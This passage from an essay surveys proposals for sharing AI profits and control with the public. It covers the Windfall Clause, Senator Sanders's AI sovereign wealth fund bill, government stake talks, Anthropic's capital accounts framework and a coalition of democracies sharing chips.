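Companies change their promises too. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and assigned anything above that to its non-profit parent. When it reorganised in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit ordinary shares instead.

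Protections are hard to add once the money starts to arrive. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* argues that the institutions that let rulers of resource-rich states avoid accountability also discourage them from reforming voluntarily. Advising such a ruler to let citizens supervise the oil money is therefore futile. If AI income works the same way, people need a binding claim on it before anyone is rich enough to refuse them.

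### The Windfall Clause

A Windfall Clause is a company's legal promise to donate part of its profits if they become enormous. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) propose in *The Windfall Clause* donation rates that rise as a company's profits grow relative to world output. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion.

| Profits as a share of world output | Share the company donates | Donation in the example |
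|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Over 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would give $488 billion a year, or just under 10% of its profits. A company that signs early expects to give up little, because such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. The low expected cost also helps the promise hold up legally, since American courts would judge it by its expected cost when the company signed. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds that if every company signed, they would be competing for a smaller prize, which might make the race less reckless.

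The clause would raise almost nothing at today's profits. It applies only to profits above 0.1% of world output, or roughly $100 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in its latest reported quarter, so it would owe nothing. Nvidia might owe 1% of its profits above the threshold. A lab could also avoid paying by spending all its income on chips and research, so that it never reported a large profit. And if only some labs signed, investors might prefer those that hadn't.

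No leading lab is known to have signed a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. The Future of Life Institute describes a related plan, the Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on Earth would have a share. Both plans would distribute income without changing who controls the AI, although whoever distributed the money would have considerable influence.

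### Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give the public a share of AI companies at once. According to its official summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50% tax on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales, payable in their own shares. The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

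The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion. Split among about 340 million people, that is slightly over $1,000 each, which matches the summary's estimate. But these payments would use up the entire payout, leaving nothing for the health care, education and housing that the fund is also supposed to support. Many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the money.

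This plan is meant to spread control as well as income. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and could try to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate them from names supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. The plan would mostly move control from a few executives to seven commissioners, spreading it only to the extent that voters could influence whom Congress and the president chose.

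Half the shares might also bring less than half the voting power. At Anthropic, half of the Class A stock would carry only about 25% of the general vote, because the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust control special shares. The Treasury would need rules to deal with such shares, and the companies would fight those rules in court. Some critics already say that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

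Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) said in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill, and President Trump could veto it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders share Senator Bernie Sanders's aims but prefer other methods. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they warn that a government that owned half of the AI industry would want its shares to rise, and might therefore weaken regulations, discourage competition and promote AI where it does harm. They think AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect favourable policies in return. They argue that Norway's oil fund hasn't made oil companies greener, and that the country's dependence on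 those companies has held back its climate policy.

One proposal is to share the income from AI through taxes, for example on the energy data centres use or the tokens models process. Another is for governments to build their own AI models as an alternative to commercial ones, to give the public some control. Swiss public institutions have built such a model, Apertus. They disclose its training data, but it is much less capable than the leading models.

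Schneier is right about the conflict of interest, but taxes don't remove it. A government that relied on a token tax would also want people to use more AI. But a tax applies to every company, so officials have less reason to favour the ones they own. A public model would give people an alternative, but it wouldn't let them decide what OpenAI or Anthropic builds, and it would offer little protection if one lab were far ahead.

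### The Trump administration's talks about shares in labs

The Trump administration has considered smaller stakes that companies would give the government voluntarily. According to Reuters' June article *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*, officials had held preliminary talks with major AI companies, and returns from the stakes might pay for a dividend to every American household. Sam Altman first suggested the idea to Trump in 2025. Anthropic was not discussing a stake.

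Officials disagreed about where the shares should go. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, preferred a national wealth fund. Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the whole idea.

In July Altman proposed that each leading AI company give the US government a 5% stake, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a*. Hill and Menke calculate in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that 5% of six large companies would be worth about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year while their price rose by 10% a year, it would raise $1.4 trillion over a decade, an average of about $410 a year for each American.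 The fund would then be empty. Hill and Menke want a permanent fund like Norway's instead.

The administration had not announced a stake in a frontier lab by early December, although CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports that Trump was considering a government stake in Nvidia. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. Democrats are expected to investigate the government's existing stakes.

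Government stakes in companies differ in how much income and control they provide. The U.S. government received no board seats with its 9.9% stake in the chip maker Intel, so that deal could spread income but gives officials little formal control. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported in October that the government's Intel shares had fallen from a peak of $61 billion to about $41 billion, so any dividend that depended on them would have been unreliable. A golden share in an AI lab, like the one in U.S. Steel, would give officials some control but the public little or no money.

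### Capital accounts and taxes

Amodei's June essay suggests that the government could pay for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains. Another option is to give everyone an investment account. Anthropic's framework, which it published alongside the essay, links each policy to the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would extend the new accounts for children to young workers, then to people in jobs that AI threatens and finally to all working-age adults. AI companies' shares could help to fund them.
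- At about 10%, it would pay unemployment benefits for longer and support people who had used them up.
- Above any previous peak, it might need new taxes on AI, a basic income or a national wealth fund. Anthropic lists these as possibilities but doesn't yet recommend any of them.

An account is harder for a government to take back than a yearly payment, because the government would have to seize property that the holder owns. But accounts grow slowly. At a 7% return, $1,000 becomes about $2,000 in ten years. An account would need to hold $240,000 to provide $1,000 a month at a 5% return. Anthropic acknowledges that accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

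Accounts and taxes both spread income without giving people any real say over AI. Small shareholders have little power, and fund managers usually vote the shares people own through funds. But Congress sets the tax rates, so voters keep control over how much they receive as long as elections matter.

The children's accounts are law, but most of the other measures are only proposals. Anthropic has set up a research fund to test some of the ideas, including ways to give workers a stake in AI's growth before AI disrupts their jobs. Amodei has an incentive to propose modest measures before Congress considers a 50% stake, though his own company would pay the higher taxes he suggests.

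### Sharing with other countries

Most of these plans would pay only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. The Windfall Clause could send money anywhere, which O'Keefe and colleagues consider one of its main advantages over taxes.

Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies whose members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely and keep them from adversaries. They would also help one another adopt AI and could approve new medicines jointly. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, including a ban on using AI for repression, and Amodei hopes the whole world eventually will.

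This plan could spread some control as well as income, because a country with its own chips can train or run models without asking an American company. But a member that relied on imported chips would still be vulnerable if the United States stopped supplying them. No government has adopted the plan, although American export controls already keep the most advanced chips from China.

The history of foreign aid suggests that countries might have to make policy concessions to join the coalition. In a study of aid from rich countries between 1960 and 2001, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that donors largely used it to buy such concessions. Leaders who needed only a few supporters to stay in power were the most willing to make them, since they could compensate those supporters for an unpopular policy. If such a leader joined for access to chips and medicine, the country's people would benefit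 only if the coalition could check that the benefits reached them.
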